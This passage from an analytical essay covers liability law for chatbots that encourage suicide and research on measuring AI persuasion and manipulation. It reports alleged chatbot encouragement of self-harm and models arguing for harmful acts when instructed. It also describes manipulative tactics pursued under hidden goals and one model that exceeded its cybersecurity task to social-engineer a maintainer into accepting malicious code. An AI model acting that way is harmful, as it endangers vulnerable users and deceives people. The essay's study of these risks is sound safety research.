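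Free speech law probably explains the narrowing. Minnesota's highest court struck out the word "encourages", and the US Supreme Court saved a federal statute in *Hansen* by giving that word a meaning close to "solicits". A court might still apply strict scrutiny to the part on suicide, because suicide is not a crime. The bill's sponsors seem to have expected this, since its opening findings describe protecting children from unaccountable AI companions as "a compelling governmental interest", which is what strict scrutiny requires. Courts don't have to accept that finding, but they usually accept protecting children as a compelling interest.

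The important part is the mental element, which is met if the company releases the chatbot while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it solicits minors to harm themselves. This is knowledge of how the chatbot tends to behave, which the company can learn from a test. Nobody at the company has to intend any message, or even know that a particular message exists. The rule also doesn't require that any child be harmed.

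But the bill sets no numerical threshold. Almost any large chatbot will eventually produce a terrible reply, and it is unclear whether one such reply in ten million makes it a chatbot that "solicits" minors. It is also unclear what counts as one offence. If the 150 messages a month in the earlier example all went to minors and each were an offence, the maximum fines would total $37.5 million a month. If the chatbot's release were a single offence, the maximum would be $250,000, a negligible amount for a large developer.

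The rest of the bill is civil. Companies would have to verify users' ages before giving them access to an AI companion, block minors from using one, and tell all chatbot users that they are talking to an AI system. Each violation could cost up to $250,000, and state attorneys general could sue to stop violations. States could keep laws that protect users at least as well as the bill does.

The GUARD Act has not become law, though Congress has since advanced other bills. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reports that the House passed a child safety package in June that conflicts with Senate versions of some of the same measures. In August a Senate committee advanced four proposals, including measures on addictive design and chatbots, and Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* notes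 that several senators had called the House package "toothless".

### The British chatbot offence that did not survive

In March 2026 the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the UK Parliament, went further than the GUARD Act by adding several chatbot offences to the *Crime and Policing Bill*, against the government's wishes. Making available a chatbot that produces illegal content, or that shows a child content harmful to children, would have been a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. Failing to assess the risk of such content properly, or to manage it, would also have been a crime. Directors who consented to the offence would have been guilty alongside the company.

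The text required no intention, knowledge or recklessness from the company. A company could defend itself by proving that it had taken reasonable steps, including a written risk assessment, and had given users a clear way to report bad content. This reverses the usual burden of proof. Since every general chatbot will eventually produce something illegal, nearly every developer would have committed the basic offence and had to rely on the defence.

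The drafting was also flawed. One clause set out what a good risk assessment for a companion chatbot should ensure. Read literally, it required the chatbot to suggest that the relationship should exclude others, which must be the opposite of what the Lords wanted.

The House of Commons rejected the offences and offered a progress report on regulation instead. On 16 April, Baroness Kidron asked the Lords to insist on them. She said that chatbots were already grooming and coercing children, and that the government had answered her with "process, not action". Lord Hanson, the minister, replied that both sides had the same objective and that the Online Safety Act was a more coherent and enforceable way to reach it (debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament). Kidron lost the vote by 121 to 115 (UK Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill*, 2026).

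Law firms have nonetheless disagreed about the result. Clyde & Co and Wiggin both describe the Act as creating an offence of supplying a chatbot that produces prohibited content. RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026) still treated the Lords' amendments as pending in June, six weeks after the Act had passed.

The Act does not include the general chatbot offence. Section 248 lets ministers make regulations about AI, and section 249 provides for the progress report that the Commons had offered instead of the offence. The Act did create narrower offences for tools that generate intimate images or child sexual abuse material, according to Osborne Clarke, but these do not cover encouraging suicide or violence.

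Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, says the Online Safety Act covers a chatbot only if it is, or is part of, a type of service the Act regulates, such as a platform where users share content. A chatbot that only talks to one person may therefore fall outside the Act. Under section 248, ministers can now extend the Act's duties on illegal content to AI services generally, including foreign ones, and let Ofcom demand information and impose fines. Fines under the existing Act can reach 10% of a company's worldwide revenue.

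Kidron told the Lords that the planned regulations would not extend to enforcement or redress. The power to make them is broad enough to cover enforcement, whether or not ministers use it that way. Her point about redress was stronger, because the Lords' version would have let a person at risk of serious harm ask a court to order a chatbot provider to act, and section 248 contains nothing similar.

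Another problem is that the Online Safety Act defines illegal content as content that amounts to an offence, and offences have mental elements. When a service decides whether a bot's content is illegal, it has to consider the state of mind of whoever controls the bot. Encouraging suicide is an offence only if someone intends to encourage it. A chatbot's message to the man in version C might therefore not be "illegal content" at all, because nobody at the company wanted him to die. The same problem would have weakened the Lords' offence for adult users. Ministers can avoid it by using section 248 to change the Act's definitions, but they will have to do so deliberately. They must report on their progress by 31 December 2026, unless they have put draft regulations before Parliament by then.

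### Raine v. OpenAI

Families who sue can avoid the problem of missing intention more simply, by treating the chatbot as a faulty product. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. That August, his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a San Francisco court.

According to their complaint, Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and gradually began to confide in it. They allege that it gave him information about methods, offered to help with a note, and discouraged him from letting his family see a sign of what he was planning. They also allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that nothing ended the conversations or alerted anyone.

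As alleged, the conversations include elements of versions A and B. But the parents do not need to prove that anyone at OpenAI wanted to encourage their son. Their main claims are strict product liability and negligence, each based on the design and the lack of adequate warnings.

Under strict liability in California, a company can be liable for a defective design regardless of what anyone there knew or intended. A design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it in a foreseeable way, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. On the second test, once the family shows that the design caused the harm, the company has to prove that the benefits were greater. Juries consider how serious and likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, how much it would have cost, and whether it would have made the product less useful.

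The 377 flags bear on whether a safer design was feasible. A company that couldn't detect a user's distress could argue that a safer design was impossible, but the parents allege that OpenAI's software did detect it. They also allege that ChatGPT flatly refused some requests for copyrighted material, so OpenAI evidently knew how to build a firm refusal.

A negligence claim concerns the developer's conduct rather than the product. The parents must show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the death. They allege that the company cut short its safety testing to release the model before a competitor's. Doing so would be a breach of duty even if everyone involved hoped that nothing would go wrong.

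In October 2025 the parents amended the complaint to allege intentional misconduct, pointing to changes in OpenAI's instructions for how the model should handle talk of suicide. Their other claims don't require proof of intent. The parents may have alleged it to seek punitive damages, which require more than carelessness, or to make causation easier to prove. Under the California decision *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), someone who negligently causes another person's mental distress is liable for that person's suicide only if the other person could not control the impulse. If the distress was inflicted intentionally, it is enough that it was a substantial factor in the suicide.

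In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI denies that it caused Adam's death. It says that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had been suicidal for years before he used it, and that he broke its terms of use. The first two points are serious, though a jury would have to weigh the referrals against whatever else the chatbot told him. In Chail's case, one sentence about living did not cancel the chatbot's reassurance about his plan. The point about terms of use is weaker, because misuse protects a manufacturer mainly when the manufacturer could not have foreseen it, and a company whose software scans messages for self-harm has plainly foreseen that people will send such messages.

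Two further defences could end such cases before they reach a jury. One is that words are not products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that product liability covers the physical book but not the ideas in it. The judge in *Garcia* drew a similar line between the app's design and its characters' ideas. A missing age check is clearly part of the design, but a tendency to agree with suicidal users is harder to classify, because it is a feature of the system that consists entirely of words.

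OpenAI also relies on Section 230, a 1996 federal law that bars courts from treating an internet service as the publisher of information that someone else provides. It protects a forum whose users post dangerous messages. ChatGPT writes its own replies, so the defence works only if a reply counts as information from the user's messages or the training data. That seems hard to justify for a sentence that appears in neither.

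### Kentucky's suit against Character.AI

A family suing over a death must prove causation, but a state can sue even when no one has died. In January 2026 Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, mainly under the state's consumer protection law. He alleges that the company exposed children to chatbots that encouraged self-harm, among other dangers, and misled the public about how safe the chatbots were.

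In a claim like this, the wrong is the unfair or deceptive business practice, so Kentucky does not have to prove that a particular conversation led a particular child to do anything. It can use test conversations, internal documents and advertisements as evidence, and it can ask the court to order changes as well as penalties. Because the evidence is about what the chatbot tends to do and what the company told parents, the case is much closer to an evaluation of the chatbot than a homicide trial would be.

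The routes differ most in how they replace intention:

| Route | State of mind to prove | Harm to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Florida's law on principals | Intent that the crime take place | A crime committed or attempted |
| GUARD Act (bill) | Knowledge or recklessness about what the chatbot does | None |
| The Lords' offence (rejected) | None, with a defence of reasonable steps | None |
| Strict product liability (*Raine*) | None | A death that the defect caused |
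| Negligence (*Raine*) | None, but a lack of reasonable care | A death that the carelessness caused |
| Consumer protection (Kentucky) | Wilfulness for penalties | No individual injury |

The GUARD Act's mental element looks the most promising of these for a criminal offence covering a chatbot that talks to millions of people. It would let the law punish a company for ignoring something it could measure, without relying on the fiction that anyone intended the chatbot's words. The offence would need a stated threshold and a sensible unit of punishment to be fair.

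### Whether liability makes chatbots worse in a crisis

Miers and Yeh object that liability will make chatbots worse at helping the people it is supposed to protect, because it gives companies an incentive to cut conversations short. A family can sue over a conversation that ended in a death, but nobody sues over one that the chatbot cut short or pays the company when a good conversation prevents a death.

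Suppose a chatbot that talks openly with people in crisis prevents 50 deaths a year and causes five. A more cautious version, which answers every mention of suicide with only a phone number, prevents ten and causes none. The open version saves 35 more lives on balance, but it also attracts five lawsuits. A company that looked only at its legal bills would choose the cautious version.

In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the parents of a young man who had killed himself sued the pastors who had counselled him, mainly for not sending him to a psychiatrist. California's Supreme Court held that the pastors had no duty to refer him to one, partly because, it reasoned, liability could discourage people from offering help.

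The Lords' amendments illustrate the danger. To count as managing the risk, a chatbot asked about suicide would have had to refer the user to the Samaritans (a UK helpline) or a similar service, but the clause did not require the rest of the reply to be useful. According to The Record, civil liberties groups similarly complained that heavy fines under the GUARD Act would lead companies to keep minors away from even basic AI tools.

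The evidence from companies so far is mixed. In October 2025, two months after the Raines sued, OpenAI reported large reductions in poor replies to people in distress, which is an improvement to its service rather than a withdrawal. The same month, Character.AI, which was facing several lawsuits, announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Miers and Yeh's argument predicts this kind of withdrawal, though whether those teenagers are worse off depends on what the conversations were like. Neither announcement proves that the lawsuits caused the changes.

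One reply is that liability for encouragement is much narrower than liability for failing to prevent a suicide. The pastors in *Nally* won because the law did not require them to do more, not because it allowed them to urge a young man to die. A company can avoid version C without ending the conversation, so Miers and Yeh's objection is weak against a rule on urging and praise. It is much stronger against a general duty to prevent harm, because any conversation with a suicidal user would then risk liability, and the company's safest choice would be to avoid such conversations.

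California's risk-benefit test also lets a company defend its design by proving how much good it does, so the 50 prevented deaths could in principle outweigh the five. In practice the company is at a disadvantage, because the jury sees the parents of one dead boy and never meets anyone who was saved. The company also needs solid evidence that its chatbot prevented the 50 deaths. A developer that believes its chatbot helps people in crisis therefore has a strong reason to commission research on this before a court asks for evidence.

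Legislators could help by giving a defence to companies that follow a tested standard of care. But if a company could earn it just by showing a helpline number, the defence would reward the behaviour that Miers and Yeh fear. The company should have to show that its chatbot rarely encourages self-harm, and that it keeps talking, takes the user's doubts seriously and gets him to real help.

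## Measuring how far AI systems influence people

A developer that wants to show its chatbot rarely does harm needs three measurements. Besides the chatbot's propensity to encourage harm and the persuasive effect of that encouragement, it has to measure exposure, which is how many people have conversations in which the harm could arise. Multiplying the three gives a rough estimate of the damage:

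extra cases of harm = people exposed × propensity × persuasive effect

OpenAI estimates that 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week show signs of suicidal planning, which is a measure of exposure. If a chatbot urged one in a thousand of them, or 1,200 people, to go ahead, and this raised each person's risk of dying by 0.1 percentage points, it would cause about one death a week. A ten-point increase would cause 120. A company can estimate exposure from its logs and the chatbot's propensity to urge suicide from test conversations, but nobody can ethically run the experiment needed to tell those two cases apart.

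### Willingness to argue for harmful acts

*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Attempt to Persuade Eval, which tests whether a model will argue for something harmful when instructed to. It uses 600 statements, 100 of which recommend plainly harmful acts such as torture or mass murder. One AI model plays a user who rejects the statement, and the model under test is told to change that user's mind. Another model then judges whether each message was an attempt to persuade. The score does not depend on whether the simulated user is persuaded.

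GPT-4o tried to persuade the user on 59 of the 100 harmful statements, but it refused every request for direct help with the same acts. Its safeguards against assisting violence evidently did not cover soliciting it, which is another reason to score assistance and solicitation separately.

The automated judge agreed with human reviewers on 84% of a sample of messages, and on 77% of those about harmful acts. Using other judges on the same conversations moved GPT-4o's rate between 56% and 65%. A gap of a few points between two models therefore means little, but the gaps in a later round of tests were far bigger. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, reported these rates for the harmful statements:

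| Model | Attempts to persuade |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Near zero |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Near zero |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, low reasoning setting | About 90% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning setting | About 25% |

The near-zero results show that developers can train this behaviour out. All of these models now have successors, though, and a good result for one version is weak evidence about the next, since Gemini's rates rose and fell from release to release.

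The test measures whether a model obeys instructions to persuade someone toward a harmful act. It fits the case of the woman who sets up a companion chatbot to talk her former husband into suicide, because she gives the chatbot a harmful goal. In version C, nobody has told the chatbot to urge the man on, and a model that refuses such instructions might still drift into doing it. The simulated user in the test also always starts out opposed to the act, whereas the man in version B already has a plan, and the danger is that the chatbot will agree with him.

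AI systems can influence people without being instructed to. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations, found that talking to an AI system shifted people's opinions even when the system's instructions did not mention persuasion. The largest shift in the study was about one point on a scale from −5 to 5. Models sometimes attempt persuasion that nobody asked for. The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), an overview from the UK government body that tests AI models, describes a model that went beyond its task of solving a cybersecurity challenge and used social engineering to try to get the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code.

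### Opinions, donations and petitions

To measure persuasive effect, researchers randomly assign some people to a persuasive conversation and others to a comparison group, and compare the average change in each. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four such experiments, with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In three of them, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human without being told which, and rated it again. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

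The AI systems moved opinions by about 13 points more than the control conversation did. The human persuaders did less well:

| Persuader | Points moved, compared with control | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

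The debaters included four world champions, had three weeks' notice, chose the topics and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They lost mainly because the AI systems wrote more in less time. A debater's average reply was 54 words long and took a minute and a half, while the AI systems produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect well, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

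The fourth experiment measured how much people donated after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The AI system raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control group, and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

These effects had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI systems' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the systems had no detectable effect on donations when participants got another chance to give. The later figure matters more for an election months away, but the immediate effect is the greater concern when someone is deciding tonight whether to go through with a suicide plan.

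*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 14,779 British adults. In the treatment groups, an AI system spent about seven minutes trying to persuade each person to sign a real petition. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. Compared with a neutral chat, the conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

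The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions, and 0.18 across eight persuasive strategies in the second experiment. Supplying information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16 points.

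The correlations are limited evidence. With only 15 data points, an observed correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. The correlations also compare conditions rather than individuals, so a person whose opinion changes could still be more likely to act. But the result for the information strategy also suggests a weak link between changing opinions and changing behaviour, and that result is enough to make opinion surveys a doubtful substitute for measuring behaviour.

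In a further analysis from the petition study, opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already had. English law on encouragement covers the second kind of influence, because it is enough to strengthen a decision that someone has already partly made. A survey of the man in version B might show no change in his opinion, because he favoured his plan from the start, even though encouragement made him carry it out.

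### Choices against the person's own interest

Choosing a worse investment is closer to self-harm than signing a petition or giving to charity. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two virtual funds, one of which was better in every respect. When a chatbot promoted the better fund, the share of people choosing it rose by over 20 percentage points. When it promoted the worse one, the share choosing the better fund fell by almost 30 points. Human advisers with a financial incentive also steered people, but much less effectively.

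Those participants presumably chose badly because the chatbot misled them about which fund was better. A man who plans to kill himself knows that he will die, but he may be wrong about other things that matter to his decision, such as whether his family would be better off without him. A chatbot that confirms such a mistake is doing something similar to the one that promoted the worse fund.

Google DeepMind has studied this kind of influence, which it calls harmful manipulation. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) define manipulation as persuasion that bypasses a person's ability to reason, for example by creating false urgency. They ran nine experiments covering public policy, investment and health supplements, with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India.

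In each experiment, Gemini 3 Pro had a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to prefer the riskier of two funds. Its instructions were either to use manipulative tactics or to pursue the goal without deceiving anyone. A control group read cards with arguments for the same side. Afterwards, participants could act on their views, for instance by staking part of a bonus on their chosen investments.

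In the policy conversations, the researchers found manipulative tactics in 30.3% of replies when the model was instructed to use them and in 8.8% when it was not. The model had a hidden goal in both cases, so the lower figure is not an estimate of how often these tactics appear in ordinary use.

The model instructed to be manipulative gave more than three times as many manipulative replies as the version without those instructions, but this made little difference to the outcome. On policy, both versions usually had more effect than the cards, and the two did not differ significantly. On investment, the manipulative version did better on only one of four measures. On health, the non-manipulative version was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences, while the manipulative version was better than both the cards and the other version at reversing them.

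Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, and disparaging other people with more. This does not prove that guilt backfires, because the model may have used guilt when a participant was already resisting.

So counting harmful messages does not measure their effect. Comparisons between AI models support the same conclusion. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models in experiments with 19,145 people and found Claude models the most persuasive. Yet Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argued for the harmful acts in the Attempt to Persuade Eval. A persuasive model that refuses to argue for harm may well be safer than a less persuasive one that always agrees to do so.

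Measurements of effect can also be too imprecise to be reassuring. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more than earlier models did, but said it saw no evidence that the model was more successful. Kowal and colleagues point out that the estimated odds of changing people's beliefs had roughly doubled, though the error bars were too wide to establish a difference. Their conclusion that the new model was probably more effective goes a little far for such noisy data, but they are right that Google's result is poor evidence of safety.

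### How many people have the conversation

A message has no effect on people it never reaches. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. Most experiments pay people to receive the message, so they measure only acceptance.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, left reception largely to chance. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks:

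- One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up.
- A second group used an ordinary chatbot.
- A third group used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a question with two answers. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot make users listen to an argument.

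The 1-point figure reflects both how persuasive the chatbot was and how often the policy came up, which for most people is presumably not often. So although it is a good estimate of a chatbot's political influence, it is a poor guide to its influence on a suicidal user. The man in the invented case brings up his plan himself, night after night, and wants to know what the chatbot thinks. His situation is more like the open conversation, except that he talks to the chatbot repeatedly and trusts it.

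The same difference limits the argument that AI persuasion has not appeared outside experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence of it there, despite strong results in studies. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also argues that turning persuasive ability into real influence may be harder than it looks. Both arguments are reasonable for elections, where a campaign has to find voters and hold their attention, but a companion chatbot already has its user's attention. An increase in a harm as rare as suicide would also be hard to detect from outside.

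Companies can measure exposure directly because they hold the conversations, but a single total is of limited use. If a chatbot behaves worse in its third week with a lonely user than on the first evening, the company needs to know how many users are in their third week and how many of those have mentioned a plan.

### From petitions to grave acts

Kowal and colleagues accept that nobody can ethically test on real people whether a chatbot could talk them into terrorism. The same is true of suicide. Even milder research can go too far. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyses a field experiment in which AI agents secretly tried to persuade Reddit users. The experiment ended early after an ethical outcry. Akbulut and colleagues used invented funds, supplements and charities because they thought causing real harm in an experiment was indefensible.

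Some risky experiments are acceptable because researchers can undo the damage. For *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI systems argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The systems could raise belief as well as lower it, and a later correction reversed the increase. Researchers cannot undo a death, so research on grave acts has to rely on proxies such as opinions, small donations and choices in games.

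These proxies show that a short conversation can change what people do, sometimes against their own interests, but we can't use them to estimate the effect on suicide. Suppose a conversation raises the share of people who sign a petition from 40% to 60%. The odds of signing rise from 2:3 to 3:2, a factor of 2.25. If a chatbot's urging multiplied the odds of suicide by the same factor among people with a risk of 1 in 1,000, their risk would rise to about 2.25 in 1,000. The increase would be about an eighth of a percentage point, compared with 20 points for the petition, but it would still mean about 125 extra deaths for every 100,000 people urged.

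Nobody knows whether the multiplier would carry over to suicide. It could be much smaller, because fear of death, of pain and of the effect on others holds most people back from suicide, while nothing comparable stops them signing a petition. Persuasion may also work differently. AI systems beat the debaters by presenting many facts, and it is doubtful that 37 checkable claims would sway a man who was having second thoughts about dying.

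The multiplier could also be larger. Participants in these experiments talked to a stranger for a few minutes, whereas some users have confided in a chatbot for months. Hackenburg and colleagues note that existing relationships between people can make messages unusually effective, and users attached to a companion chatbot may respond in the same way. Akbulut and colleagues list companionship, romance and mental health among the settings they did not test.

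On this evidence, a large effect on petitions or donations is a reason to worry that an AI system could also influence people toward more serious acts, but a small effect doesn't rule that out. Evaluators should prefer proxies that resemble encouragement, in which the participant is already inclined to act, has some doubts, and stands to lose something by going ahead.

### The few people behind an average

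Opinion experiments could easily miss a large effect on a few people. If one participant in 1,000 shifted by 50 points and the rest did not change, the average would move by 0.05 points. The main comparisons by Hackenburg and colleagues have margins of error of about 1.5 points, thirty times as large. Their finding that AI systems beat humans in 45 of 49 subgroups is limited evidence about people in an acute crisis, who are probably scarce in paid online surveys.

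In experiments on conspiracy theories, AI systems could move average belief substantially in either direction, but Costello and colleagues found that arguing against a theory produced more of the very large changes. Researchers should therefore report how many participants' beliefs changed by more than a stated amount. They should report the same figure for the control group, since some people give erratic answers whether or not an AI system tries to persuade them.

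Averages cause a second problem when they go into the formula for extra harm. Suppose that a small group of users is more likely than others to receive encouragement and also more easily swayed by it:

| Kind of conversation | Users | Propensity | Increase in risk if encouraged | Extra cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 990,000 | 0.1% | 0.1 points | 1 |
| Long and dependent | 10,000 | 5% | 10 points | 50 |

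The true total is about 51 cases. An evaluator who multiplied the average propensity (0.149%) by the average effect (0.199 points) and a million users would get about three, because the averages hide the fact that the chatbot behaves worst with the people it affects most. This pattern is quite likely in practice, as long conversations may both weaken a chatbot's safeguards and deepen a user's trust. An evaluator can avoid the error by multiplying propensity, effect and number of users within each group before adding up the results.

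### Simulated users

Researchers can put a simulated user through conversations that no volunteer should have. The simplest simulated users follow a script, like the delusional user in the tests by Au Yeung and colleagues. His next message is the same whether the chatbot has just comforted him or agreed that he is being followed, so his messages cannot show whether the reply made things worse.

A simulated user played by another AI model responds to what the chatbot writes, but only as that model predicts a person in crisis would. Akbulut and colleagues found that their model used more manipulative tactics with synthetic participants than with real ones, probably because the two behave differently in conversation. Simulated users therefore exaggerated the model's propensity to manipulate in that study, but they could also hide a failure that occurs only when a real user is vague, changes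 the subject or conceals how bad things are.

Researchers can't measure persuasive effect with simulated users. A model that generates text describing a change of mind has not changed its mind in the way a person does, and it can't die as a result of being persuaded. Kowal and colleagues built an option to track the simulated user's belief but left it out of their results.

Simulated users would be most valuable for testing long conversations, because short tests can mislead. When Kowal and colleagues extended their conversations to ten rounds, the models attempted persuasion less often, partly because they began agreeing with the user. The standard test used three rounds. Agreement is harmless in that test because the simulated user rejects the harmful act, but agreeing with the man in version B would mean approving his plan. To detect this, an evaluator needs a simulated user who favours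 the harmful act from the start, and far more than three rounds.

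## Thresholds for evaluating developers

A developer that tests its chatbot's behavior has to decide which results are bad enough to delay a release. A threshold settles this before the results come in by specifying what to measure, what to compare the result with, what level is too high, and what the developer must do if the result reaches that level. European law and several AI companies already have thresholds for manipulation, but most of them concern large-scale influence, so they are poorly suited to a chatbot's influence on one person in a private conversation.

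### The EU ban on manipulative systems

Two of the bans in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act concern AI systems that influence people. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, Article 5(1)(a) covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Either ban applies only if the system has the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour in a way that makes significant harm reasonably likely.

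According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, material distortion in Article 5(1)(a) means that a technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they would not have made without the technique. The European Commission's guidelines also require a plausible causal link between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm.

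The ban does not require the two elements that are hardest to prove against a chatbot company in a criminal court. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes in a summary of the guidelines that no human needs to have intended to deceive anyone. The harm also does not need to have happened. Freshfields, another law firm, reports that an effect can count if it is only "likely" to arise or "capable" of arising, and that significant harm includes physical and psychological harm.

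Version C of the invented case could fall under either ban, though it fits neither perfectly. Openly urging a man to die is not obviously a manipulative technique, but lying about his family to persuade him would be deceptive. The ban on exploiting vulnerability applies whatever technique is used, and long-term depression may well count as a disability. Loneliness or a sudden crisis is harder to fit into its list of vulnerabilities. The problem with Version B is that the man already has a plan, so praising it may not lead him to a decision he would not otherwise have made. The praise would still be enough for the English offence.

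A company that breaks either ban may not sell or operate the system in the EU, and can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But the Act does not specify how many bad conversations make a system prohibited. A regulator would have to decide whether one terrible reply in a million is a property of the system or an accident.

### The EU code of practice

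The AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to comply. The code is voluntary, and the European Commission says its safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that developers who follow the code must always assess, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The others are weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and loss of control over AI. Developers estimate how likely and severe each risk is and decide whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, they add safeguards and repeat the process until it is.

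The code sets no numerical threshold for manipulation. Each developer defines and justifies its own risk levels, so two companies could get the same test result and reach opposite conclusions while both comply with the code. Its description of harmful manipulation also concentrates on large populations and powerful decision-makers, so a chatbot that encourages suicide one user at a time is a poor fit. That case seems to belong more naturally under the requirement that developers look for other systemic risks to public health and safety.

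### Google DeepMind's critical capability level

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026, version 3.1) is built around "critical capability levels", which are abilities that could lead to severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. A model reaches the level for harmful manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, to an extent that could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale compared with a world without generative AI. The company calls this level exploratory and expects it may change substantially.

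Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) explains how the company tests for manipulation. The study had 610 participants and a design much like that of the company's nine manipulation experiments, with flashcards as the baseline. The researchers measured changes in opinion and willingness to donate or sign a petition, and used an odds ratio to compare people who talked to the model with people who read the flashcards.

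Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that the model's highest odds ratio was 3.6, the same as Gemini 3 Pro's. If 20% of the people reading flashcards changed their minds, an odds ratio of 3.6 would mean that about 47% of those talking to the model did. The company reported that this was below its alert threshold, which is set below the critical level to give early warning. Neither document gives the odds ratio that would have crossed the alert threshold, so outsiders cannot tell how close the model came.

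Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often, even when it was told only to help a simulated user reach a decision, but this had little bearing on the threshold. The critical level concerns deliberate misuse, so Google DeepMind relies mainly on the study of persuasive effect. That makes sense for a propagandist who will tell the model to manipulate people anyway, but much less for the man in version C, who gave no such instruction and is endangered by what the model does unprompted.

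When a model crosses the alert threshold, Google DeepMind must assess how near it is to the critical level and draw up a response plan. The plan may include changing the alert threshold if the company judges that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still distant. A model that reaches the critical level can go on general release only after an internal governance body finds the remaining risk acceptable. The developers must justify the release with a "safety case", a structured argument backed by evidence. The company also recommends stronger security for the model's weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to copy it.

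*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgment with little outside accountability. The criticism seems fair, since the company chooses the threshold, runs most of the tests and decides what the result means. A more important gap for encouragement is that the framework's lower "tracked" levels, which address significant but not severe harm, cover only weapons, AI research and misalignment. A model that contributed to a few dozen suicides a year might never come near a level designed for harm on a severe scale.

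Google DeepMind still tests for harmful manipulation. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, includes a full assessment with a section on independent external testing. Other developers also assess it. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) groups it with weapons and cybersecurity, and Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) includes persuasion and manipulation among seven critical risks.

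### OpenAI and Anthropic

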